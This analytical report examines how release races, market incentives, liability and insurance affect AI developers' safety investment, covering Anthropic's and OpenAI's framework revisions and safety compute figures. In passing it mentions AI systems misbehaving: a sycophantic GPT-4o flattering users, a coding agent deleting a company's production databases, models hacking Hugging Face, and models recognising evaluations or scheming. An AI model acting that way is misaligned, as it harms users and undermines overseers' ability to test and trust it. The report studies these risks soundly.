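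Several layers of protection make the limit of safe operation harder to see, because a team can weaken one layer without any visible effect while the others hold. If an AI developer protects a model with refusal training, filters and monitoring, and each layer independently misses 10% of dangerous requests, one dangerous request in 1,000 gets past all three. If each team then lets its own layer's miss rate double to 20%, which it may consider tolerable, the number that get through rises eightfold, to eight in 1,000.

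Stricter rules do little to stop safety standards from loosening. Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* summarises Rasmussen's view that people never follow rules to the letter, so investigators can find a broken rule after almost any accident. A safety campaign counters the loosening only while managers keep it up. Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible to the people working near it and to help them learn to recover control. For an AI developer, that would mean tests that measure how much safety margin is left, since a pass alone doesn't show whether the margin is wide or almost gone.

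### How urgent testing crowds out better tests

Suppose a developer has 40 evaluator-weeks a quarter for testing new models. Each model gets 20 evaluator-weeks if the company releases two that quarter, but only 8 if it releases five. To keep the old standard with five releases, the company would need 100 evaluator-weeks, or two and a half times the staff. Given the release pressure described earlier, standards will fall if managers leave the team at its old size.

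Automated tests could make up the difference, but a busy team tends to put off building and maintaining them. Nelson Repenning and John Sterman, who study management at MIT, call the result a capability trap in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001). When an organisation falls behind, its staff can work harder or improve the way they work. Working harder helps immediately, while improvement takes time away from urgent work and helps later, so people cut improvement first. Output rises for a while, then falls as equipment and methods decay, which leaves the staff even less time for improvement.

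The table applies this to the team with five releases a quarter, showing weeks of testing per model, adjusted for the effectiveness of the testing tools. In the first column, the team spends 10 of its 40 weeks on the tools, just enough to keep them up to date. In the second, it spends all 40 weeks on testing, and the tools lose 10% of their effectiveness each quarter as the models outgrow them. In the third, it does the same for a year and then returns to spending 10 weeks on tools, which restores 10 percentage points of effectiveness each quarter, starting the quarter after the return, before subtracting that quarter's decay.

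| Quarter | Keeps up tool work | Drops tool work | Drops it for a year, then resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| 7 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 4.5 |

Dropping tool work looks like the right decision for three quarters. Resuming it then makes testing worse for half a year before it helps. Repenning and Sterman found that managers often misread the decline because they see staff effort more easily than the state of the equipment. They conclude that people are not working hard enough and add pressure. To escape, an organisation has to protect time for improvement and accept a temporary drop in output, or bring in extra people until the improvement pays off. An AI developer also has the option of releasing fewer models.

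Adding people can't speed up some tests. When Anthropic (2026) announced a new version of its safety framework, it wrote that laboratory trials of biological risk take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish.

In its 2025 safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it could now develop and deploy better models "more often than ever". It therefore introduced automated evaluations for every model the framework covers, with periodic deeper investigations to check that these tests measure the right things. In the same revision, OpenAI gave less priority to safety drills, which it said it was replacing with continuous attempts to break its own safeguards.

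The technology news site The Decoder noted that this revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. All three accounts of drift would predict shorter reviews, but successful automation would also shorten them, and the length of a review does not show how many faults it finds.

Shorter tests could in turn strengthen the pressure to deploy. Once a company plans its launches and sales around 8 weeks of work per model, going back to 20 weeks means postponing launches that customers and investors already expect. Deployment incentives and reduced safety investment would then reinforce each other. This is plausible, but the companies' documents do not show whether it happens.

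### Anthropic's changes to its own rules

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced this pledge. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

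Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay "highly capable" models, which include those able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

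Neither condition covers a close rival with weak safeguards. The race models predict the most pressure to cut corners in that case, and Anthropic has not promised to delay in it. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, but that freedom doesn't require a manager who wants to release a model to wait.

Anthropic said it dropped the pledge mainly because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." It added that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

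It had changed several rules before that.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The time limit between full evaluations rises from three months to six | The shorter interval favoured frequent tests over thorough ones |
| October 2024 | Informal estimates replace a fixed sixfold safety buffer for further scaling | The science of evaluation could not support a precise buffer |
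| May 2025 | One security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | The few employees able to steal a model do not much affect the risks in question |
| February 2026 | The pledge to pause becomes conditional on what competitors do | A company that pauses alone could leave the world less safe |

The policy changes of October 2024 resemble Vaughan's sequence. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the full letter of its requirements. Among them, it completed one set of evaluations three days late, and in one domain it did not design the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk, and then relaxed the rules on the evaluation deadline and the buffer.

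The comparison is imperfect. Anthropic published the shortfalls itself, and taking three extra days for better tests is far less serious than a damaged rocket. It also responded to another shortfall, the absence of some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, by tracking such gaps without changing the requirement. But a company that breaks a rule, judges the breach harmless and then loosens the rule should expect outsiders to ask whether it would ever have judged the breach harmful.

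### OpenAI's clause on rival releases

In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself a way to lower its safety requirements in response to a competitor. It announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system with weaker protection. Fortune (2025) reported that this provision drew criticism.

The framework allows this adjustment only if OpenAI rigorously confirms that the rival has released such a system, judges that adjusting does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly announces the change. OpenAI must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, which it says is meant to avoid a race to the bottom.

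That last condition prevents the clause from starting, by itself, a race in which developers keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. But the least careful developer still determines how far the others may lower theirs. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 90 and a rival at 60. OpenAI could drop to 61 but no lower. A rival with the same clause could not use it to go below 60, because OpenAI would still be more careful.

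The condition about overall risk is weaker. Once a dangerous system is on the market, the extra danger from a second one may look small. If five developers in turn each accepted a 4% increase in overall risk as not meaningful, the total risk would rise by about 22%. Each developer would compare its decision with the latest accepted level of risk, as in Vaughan's account. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews these decisions, also considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, so the baseline can influence decisions even when nobody invokes the clause.

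OpenAI's reasoning has some merit. If a rival has already made a capability available to anyone who wants it, OpenAI's strict safeguards may inconvenience its customers and prevent little harm. The argument is stronger for information, which a malicious user can get from either company, than for a model that might cause harm on its own, because a second such model adds a separate danger.

### When users liked the model and testers did not

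The best documented launch decision of this kind concerned a much less dangerous product, an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, and it made the model sycophantic. Its replies flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the decision to launch the update. Automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had researchers working on related issues, but its launch process did not include a test for sycophancy. Managers had to choose between the testers'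 impressions and the favourable evaluation results and user feedback. They decided to launch, which the company later called "the wrong call".

The favourable figures were less independent of the model's training than they looked. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also uses these ratings when it tries out a new model on users before launch. A model that has learned to win approval should do well in a trial that measures approval. OpenAI believes that the added signal, along with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The only other evidence came from tests aimed at other faults and from the testers' unease, which OpenAI gave the least weight. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

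OpenAI's decision resembled the one made the night before Challenger's launch in that people with relevant experience had doubts they couldn't quantify, and the organisation treated the lack of numbers as a reason to proceed. OpenAI mentions no deadline or rival in its account, so the account is not evidence that competition caused the mistake. It also describes only one decision, whereas drift happens over a series of them.

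OpenAI's response afterwards is evidence against drift. The company promised to treat behavioural faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests and give more weight to hands-on testing. But the error was visible to millions of users within days and easy to undo, and these are the conditions in which a balancing loop works best. If testing missed a model's ability to help with biological weapons, that ability might stay hidden for years, and rolling back the model would not undo the harm.

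### Relying on AI to check AI

Safety standards can also loosen because a developer's models work well. Six reviewers examined a safety case by Google DeepMind, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways harm could still occur, including one that requires no scheming.

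Teams start by using AI for low-risk jobs such as documentation and routine software tests. The model does good work, so they give it more freedom and check it less. They then hand over tasks that senior engineers used to do, and supervise those less over time too. Eventually the model writes most of the new software, or runs much of the research on its successors, and the staff no longer understand the systems well enough to notice when something goes wrong. A later and more dangerous model could then exploit weaknesses that nobody has seen.

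Barrett and colleagues call this scenario "highly plausible" where robust oversight is missing. They constructed it from what they know of organisations in other industries and did not observe it at DeepMind, which gave them few details of its internal controls. They could not tell whether DeepMind used the safety case to decide on deployment or wrote it as research.

The conditions for the scenario exist elsewhere in the industry. If Anthropic's staff had spent no more hours on review while their output of code rose eightfold, each line would have received an eighth as much review time. AI can do some of the reviewing, but an AI reviewer built on the same model that wrote the code may miss the same errors. Anthropic recognises the danger in its policy and calls for very high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments. The policy also includes a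 plan to have AI analyse the logs of all critical development work for signs of trouble.

Outside reviewers might notice what insiders have come to accept, but they need time. Barrett and colleagues' six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, roughly 16 working weeks in total. The imaginary company with five releases a quarter had 8 weeks for each model, and it would have launched all five before such a review ended.

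### Learning or drift

Developers describe their revisions as corrections to rules that did not work. In its announcement, Anthropic credits its old policy with achievements such as better filters against requests about chemical and biological weapons. But the company found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, which largely did not happen. It adds that some safeguards at the higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

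This is good evidence that the old rules needed work, but weaker evidence for dropping the pledge to pause. The pledge was meant for cases where Anthropic could not build adequate safeguards, so finding that some safeguards were out of reach is a reason to expect a pause and doesn't show that pausing is unworkable. Only the argument about collective action supports giving up the pledge itself, and its strength depends on whether rivals would continue developing AI at full speed. Anthropic could instead have defined the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply, but it says it rejected this option because doing so would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

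Learning and drift can produce the same revised document, but they should leave different evidence behind.

| What to examine | Sign of learning | Sign of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The company changes a rule when it finds a fault in it | It changes a rule when the rule is about to delay a release |
| Direction | Some revisions make releases harder | Revisions that affect releases nearly all make them easier |
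| Effectiveness | The new method finds at least as many known faults as the old one | Nobody compares the two, or the new method finds fewer |
| Dissent | Testers with no stake in the launch support the change | Managers overrule testers because of schedules or sales figures |

Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard in May 2025, the same month it first activated the safeguards that include that standard. The timing fits two explanations. The company may have made the change because it was convenient with the deadline approaching, or the deadline may have led staff to read the requirement closely for the first time and notice that it did not match the threat.

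In 2026 Anthropic added regular risk reports and, in some cases, external review. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must now approve any decision to proceed that rests largely on the argument that rivals create the risk anyway. Since April the trust can also request an external review and approve the choice of reviewer. These additions mostly concern reporting and scrutiny, while several of the rules that Anthropic removed or narrowed could have delayed a model. This pattern is slight evidence of drift, although a company that wrote cautious rules in 2023, when it knew little, would expect to relax some of them as it learned more. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI instead added new grounds for blocking a launch.

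Frequent revisions make the record harder to judge. The change log in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) lists four versions in the policy's first 29 months and five in the next five months. Many of the later edits are small clarifications. Anthropic seems aware of the danger of loosening its standards, since it has promised to avoid weakening its published safety goals "simply because we are unable to achieve them."

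The most informative thing to measure would be how well a company's tests find faults. A developer could plant 20 known faults in a test model and give it to two teams, one using the old procedure and one using the new. If the old procedure took 20 weeks to find 16 faults and the new one finds 16 in 8 weeks, the company has learned to test faster. If the new one finds only 9, the company has lowered its standard. OpenAI already uses deeper investigations by experts to check its automated tests, so it may have some of the necessary data. Publishing the results over several releases would show whether its tests have kept up with its models, without waiting for an accident to reveal it.

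## When customers, liability and insurance reward safety

Customers as well as developers find faults in AI models, and a business that loses money because its chatbot gave bad advice has good reason to pay for a safer one. Wider deployment could therefore raise safety investment, since more customers would have something to lose. Courts and insurers could strengthen this effect by making companies pay for harm to other people.

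### A market in which buyers pay for failures

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy models one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. His example is travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs, but if it gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider isn't directly harmed.

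The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm separately over a fee. Each firm decides how much training to add for its own use, and finally how much to sell. Its cost per unit sold is:

Cost = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

The firm trains on k examples of its own and the provider on n. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general examples help a particular firm less than the firm's own do. β measures how quickly failures become rarer with more data, b is the cost of failures that more data could prevent, and a covers all other costs. A firm adds examples until the last one costs as much as it saves, which gives it a target for the total:

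Target = (β·b·A/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

Here λ is the price of one example, and A measures how much the firm's profit rises when its unit cost falls. The provider's training counts towards the target, so a firm does less training of its own if the provider has done more.

Suppose five competing firms sell fairly similar products (0.8 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1), and one of them prevents failures that would have cost it $1 million at its current sales. By Tsoy's formulas, that firm gains $1.41 million, because lower costs also let it take business from its rivals. The rivals lose $1.03 million between them, and consumers gain $0.81 million. The industry as a whole gains only $0.38 million, so each firm has a much stronger reason to invest in preventing failures than a cartel would.

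The table compares the firms' target with the levels that would be best for industry profit and for market welfare (profits plus consumers' gains). Each row sets β to 1 and the level best for industry profit to 100.

| Firms | Similarity of products | Best for industry profit | What the market produces | Best for market welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 100 | 115 | 132 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 100 | 153 | 158 |
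| 5 | 0.8 | 100 | 191 | 176 |

In the last row, the firms invest more in safety than is best even for market welfare. But market welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, so the row doesn't show that society gets too much safety.

Competing firms invest more in safety than they would if they set investment jointly, but adding firms can reduce what each one invests. At a similarity of 0.8, going from two firms to five lowers each firm's target by about 20%, because each sells less and so has less to lose from failures.

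The provider's training helps every buyer, so it becomes more valuable as the number of buyers grows. However, the provider earns only its fee, which captures part of the gain. If the fee is a flat subscription that captures half of the gain, and ρ is 0.5, the provider trains on only about a quarter as many examples as would be best for everyone. The buyers would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each negotiates alone. As long as the buyers do some training themselves, they make up the shortfall at a higher cost, and the products end up equally safe. With enough buyers, the provider does all the training, and each additional buyer then raises total safety.

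Market growth also raises safety investment. With β at 1, a market four times as large doubles the firms' target. Each sale then carries half the preventable risk, but there are four times as many sales, so total preventable failures double. Safety spending doubles while its ratio to sales halves, so deployment can raise the amount of safety investment even as it lowers its share.

### Audits, fines and subsidies

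Tsoy compares several ways for a government to raise safety above the market level.

| Measure | Effect on safety | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of the firms' finished products against a minimum | Improves safety if the minimum is above what the firms would choose anyway | Firms earn less and may stop using the model |
| Audits of the provider's model against a minimum | The provider does more; firms may do less, but total safety doesn't fall | A provider facing a very strict minimum may leave the market |
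| Higher fines for accidents | Preventing failures becomes worth more | Lower profits may slow adoption |
| Subsidies for safety training | Works if the money goes to the firms while they still train, and otherwise to the provider | The government has to find the money |

If β is 1, a fine would have to quadruple the cost of preventable failures to double the firms' target. A subsidy covering half the price of each example would raise the target by 41%. Subsidising the provider could also correct its underinvestment, and the government could recover part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit.

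These results assume perfect enforcement and identical firms. Real buyers differ a lot. For example, a hospital has more to lose from a wrong answer than a game maker does. Tsoy finds that the provider responds similarly when firms differ, though the formulas become harder to interpret. He also assumes that AI doesn't give any firm a large enough advantage to drive others out of business. The model covers common errors that become steadily rarer with more data, and excludes catastrophic risks.

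### Why this fits with the race models

Tsoy's travel agencies compete on cost, failures raise their costs, and they gain nothing from being first. The developers in the race models compete to release first, and safety work delays them. A real developer can be in both situations at once. It may train its model to make fewer mistakes because business customers want that, and in the same month shorten a test of the model's knowledge of biological weapons because a rival is about to launch.

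Tsoy also sketches a market with several providers. If buyers can't switch easily, competition between providers lowers their fees and leaves safety investment unchanged. The providers in this version still don't race to release, so it has little bearing on frontier developers. Firms that use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, generally end up with less safety training in total because no provider does the training for all of them.

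### What customers have rewarded so far

Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Anthropic claims more broadly in its prospectus that "the market will reward" reliable and trustworthy AI. Wang and Soni report for Reuters that, in the same prospectus, the company describes the returns on safety investment as unclear and says that new models drive usage and revenue. New models could drive revenue while the market also rewards safety if each model is safer than the last, but then Anthropic's sales can't show which improvement customers paid for. A better test would compare sales of two models with similar abilities and prices but different safety records.

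The third quarter of 2026 offers rough evidence on whether customers reward safety. Anthropic's growth slowed while OpenAI's improved model won over customers, even though OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face that summer. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, on thezvi, Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to data retention problems with Anthropic's Fable model, which suggests that buyers care about protecting their own data. The hack harmed Hugging Face rather than OpenAI's customers, so those customers had little direct reason to leave.

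The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow its tools in certain offensive operations, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which cites Politico. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it could also lose government contracts because of its public positions on safety and regulation. Military buyers have unusual needs, but the case shows that customers can penalize safety limits they don't want.

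Share prices offer little support for Anthropic's claim. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) uses 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 to track different kinds of AI risk, and tests whether shares more exposed to each kind earn different returns. It finds consistent evidence of this only for misinformation. The paper suggests that heavy news coverage of misinformation tends to signal clearer AI policy. This kind of result can't show that investors favour careful developers.

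Investors seem to react to AI incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Jiang and colleagues which found that share prices move less after an incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. A company might therefore reduce the effect on its share price by writing a better warning, without making its product safer.

### Making developers pay for harm

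Liability could give a developer a reason to protect people who never bought its product. Roughly, the expected cost to its owners is:

Cost = chance of harm × chance that victims win × the smaller of the damages and the company's value

A safeguard that lowers the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points saves society $5 billion on average. If the developer is worth $1.5 trillion, its owners can't lose more than that, so the safeguard saves them at most $1.5 billion. If victims would win only one case in four, that maximum falls to $375 million. The owners would then refuse to pay $1 billion for a safeguard worth five times as much to society. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm it causes, and Choi and colleagues' condition for the right level of liability fails for such a company.

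Smaller claims are already reaching the courts. *The coverage gap*, from aicentral, reports that Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google. Google's AI search summaries had described a nonexistent lawsuit by the state attorney general against the company. Wolf River says it lost $25 million in sales in 2024 as customers cancelled contracts. The error hurt Wolf River's sales rather than Google's, and only a court can make Google pay for the loss.

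Section 230, a US law, has given internet companies strong protection against claims over what their users post. It may protect AI companies less because their models contribute to the content, according to a Moody's Analytics report described in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Specialist insurers quoted in the article put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars.

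Companies sometimes change their behaviour after a legal settlement. In March 2021, a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement between Meta and Facebook users in Illinois, and that November the company stopped using face recognition on Facebook. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute this and similar changes to pressure from courts, regulators or the press, though the order of events alone doesn't prove that the payment caused the shutdown.

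It may matter little for safety whether the developer or its business customer is liable. A tribunal ordered Air Canada to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented, so the cost fell on the company using the AI. In Tsoy's model, moving part of such a liability to the developer leaves safety unchanged, because the developer raises its fee to match. This result depends on both sides being able to pay. Adding new liability raises investment if training can prevent most of the harm. If it can't, the extra cost may cut profits so much that the companies invest less.

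It is harder to make a developer pay for harm that is spread thinly over many people. If ten million people each lose $20, the total is $200 million, but few of them would hire a lawyer. To see which harms companies treat as financial risks, Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the US-listed companies involved. They checked whether each company had told investors about that type of risk, either before the incident or in its next filing.

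The companies had disclosed the type of risk behind 67% of system failures, such as false answers and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation, damage to the news media and concentration of power. Alphabet, for example, had disclosed the type of risk behind an incident in which its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type behind changes to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%.

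Disclosure is an imperfect sign of cost. A company as large as Amazon may leave out an incident because its cost is small relative to total revenue, and the study excludes private companies such as OpenAI. The share of incidents whose type of risk went undisclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, so companies now recognise far more AI risks as their own. Disclosure of harms to society barely improved, with 96% still undisclosed since 2024.

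### What insurance can add

Insurance can make a developer pay now for the risk of a lawsuit years away. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for $50 million and expects a 2% chance of paying out in full in any given year. Leaving aside its own expenses, it would charge $1 million a year. If better testing halved the risk and the insurer could verify this, the developer would save $500,000 a year.

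If the insurer charged everyone the same, the developer would save nothing by testing and would no longer pay for its own accidents. It would then have less reason to be careful, which is another form of moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurer, argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Those efforts can include inspections, deductibles and refusing to cover careless companies.

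At today's coverage limits, insurance offers the largest AI developers only a tiny reward for safety. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, Hindustan Times reports. Anthropic took in that much revenue every six and a half hours, on average, in the third quarter. The head of another AI insurer said that the largest developers want to buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident, according to CBS News.

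*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains that insurers want losses to be random, possible to estimate and limited in size. But a fault in a widely used model could cause thousands of losses at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims from one provider's error, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). At $5 million each, those claims would total $50 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that catastrophes in the low tens of billions would strain private insurers and that larger ones would be almost uninsurable.

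Insurers are also limiting what they cover for businesses that use AI. Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk falls under policies that neither include nor exclude it. In January 2026, the body that writes standard US policy forms introduced optional exclusions. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* reports that one removes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury caused by generative AI from general liability cover. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026, although few were in use.

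Specialised AI policies also leave gaps. Some exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could describe any frontier model. Cyber policies often have a much lower limit for AI losses and are written for damage caused by an intruder. They might not cover an incident like the one in April 2026, when a coding agent used a valid access key to delete the production databases of a company called PocketOS Software in nine seconds.

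Gaps in insurance could encourage safety, because an uninsured business bears the full cost of its AI's failures. In Tsoy's model, this makes the business demand more safety. It might also use less AI.

Customers already put pressure on developers over faulty products, so Trout thinks insurance could improve on the market most where the harm is catastrophic and falls on third parties. Commercial insurers offer the least cover for this kind of harm. He proposes requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes through a specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, which its policyholders own. In a mutual, each developer would have a financial reason to watch the others. He would bar developers from using an insurer that they own alone, because it would be inspecting its own parent company.

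### Safety that buyers cannot see

Customers can only reward safety that they can observe, and have little reason to pay for it if someone else suffers the harm.

| | The buyer suffers the harm | Other people suffer it |
|---|---|---|
| **The buyer can see the danger** | An agent deletes the buyer's files. The buyer will pay for a safer model. | A chatbot invents accusations against a stranger. The buyer may not care, but the victim can sue. |
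| **The buyer can't see the danger** | A model writes code with a hidden security flaw. The buyer would pay for safety that someone could verify. | A model can help build a biological weapon. Neither sales nor lawsuits give much warning. |

Users can even prefer a fault that harms them, as some seemed to with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

Rare failures are hard for any one customer to notice. If a model does something dangerous once in a million tasks, a company that gives it 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Across a billion tasks from all its customers, the same model would fail about 1,000 times. Shared records of incidents would therefore help buyers more than their own experience.

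Customers may not get the safety they want if they can't verify it. Suppose a test costs the developer $2 per customer and would be worth $5 to a customer who could verify the result. If customers can't tell tested models from untested ones, they pay the same for both, and the developer who runs the test earns $2 less on each sale. An auditor who could certify the test for less than $3 per customer would make testing profitable. Certification wouldn't do this for a test of whether a model can help build biological weapons, because most customers gain nothing from the certificate.

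Insurers could act as auditors of this kind. They often base AI policies on simulated tests of a model's error rate, which Hindustan Times describes as a de facto audit. The venture capitalist David Sacks, a member of a White House AI task force, has suggested that an insurer could refuse to cover executives who had received internal reports of a safety problem. That threat might make executives act on the reports, or it might discourage staff from writing them.

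Even the developer may not be able to see some dangers. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic says in its prospectus that models may recognise when they are being evaluated, which creates "a significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety. A model that behaves well only when tested could also pass an insurer's simulation and get its developer a lower premium.

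## What developers spend on safety, and what changed after the 2026 incidents

Customers and insurers who can't check a model's safety might want to know how much its developer spends on safety, but developers publish little about this, and the few figures they have released measure different things. Their conduct in the second half of 2026 is better evidence than these figures. After their models broke into other organisations' computer systems, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, held back some models and moved staff to safety work, while continuing to release other products.

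### Anthropic's figure of 6%

Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research and development compute for safety in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. The company counted work including alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and evaluations, according to Infobae. Safety's share was about 12% of the compute used for research directed by AI agents, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The two figures are shares of different totals, although Ghaffary combines them as 6 to 12%, which makes them look like a range.

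If the 12% and 6% figures follow the same counting rule, agents directed at most half of the research compute, because 12% of more than half would exceed 6% of the total. If they directed a quarter of it, the safety share of the other three-quarters was 4%. That share is probably lower because it includes large training runs, which count as capability work.

Anthropic spent about $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, according to its prospectus. If the July share also applied to those six months, safety work used roughly $356 million of compute, or 4% of the total compute bill of $8.95 billion. That estimate excludes salaries.

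In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. If research compute quadruples every year, a safety budget that stays the same size falls from 6% of the total to 1.5% in a year. To keep the share at 6%, Anthropic would have to quadruple its safety compute too, and it might run short of people to design useful experiments before it ran short of chips.

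Gan cites a 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and other researchers that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is far below that, although a budget also includes salaries, and counting them would probably raise the safety share.

### OpenAI's promises of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to spend 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* reports that on 1 August 2024, Altman described the commitment as "at least 20% of the computing resources" for safety efforts across the entire company. He presented this as the same promise, but the 20% now applied to a different total and a different purpose.

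The size of the promise depends heavily on which total it is a share of. Suppose a company has secured 100 units of compute when it makes its promise. It uses all of them in the first year, and its use then triples every year, which is about how fast Josh You finds OpenAI's compute spending growing. Over four years it uses 4,000 units. The 2023 wording would commit 20 of those units to safety, or 0.5%, while the 2024 wording would commit 800, or 20%.

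The pledge's purpose also broadened from aligning superintelligence to safety across the company. Aligning superintelligence is a small part of that work, which can include filters and abuse monitoring that the products need anyway. Between the two statements, several members of OpenAI's safety and superalignment teams left, and one of them said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI does not appear to have published how much compute it provided under either version of the pledge. The 2023 pledge therefore can't be counted as spending.

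Another 20% figure dates from August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a new system for monitoring its strongest models. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the system adds about 20% to the compute for the work it monitors, though the amount varies a lot with the task. If monitored work takes up 40% of a company's compute, a 20% increase for that work adds 8% to the total. Some headlines wrongly reported the 20% as the share of OpenAI's resources devoted to safety.

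| Developer and date | Percentage | Of what | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | 20% | Compute secured by that date, over four years | Aligning superintelligence |
| OpenAI, August 2024 | At least 20% | "Computing resources", with no period stated | Safety across the company |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | About 6% | One week's compute for AI research and development | Alignment, interpretability, evaluations and similar work |
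| Anthropic, July 2026 | About 12% | The part of that compute that AI agents direct | Safety projects |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About 20% | Added to the compute for monitored work | Monitoring |

### What developers do not disclose

No two companies' figures in the table measure the same thing. To compare them, an outsider would need each developer's total compute, its split between research and customers, and its rule for counting work that serves both safety and capability. The split alone can change safety's share of total compute. According to estimates Gan collects, OpenAI put about three-quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. If a developer with that split had used 6% of its research compute for safety in both years, safety's share of its total compute would have fallen from 4.5% to 3%.

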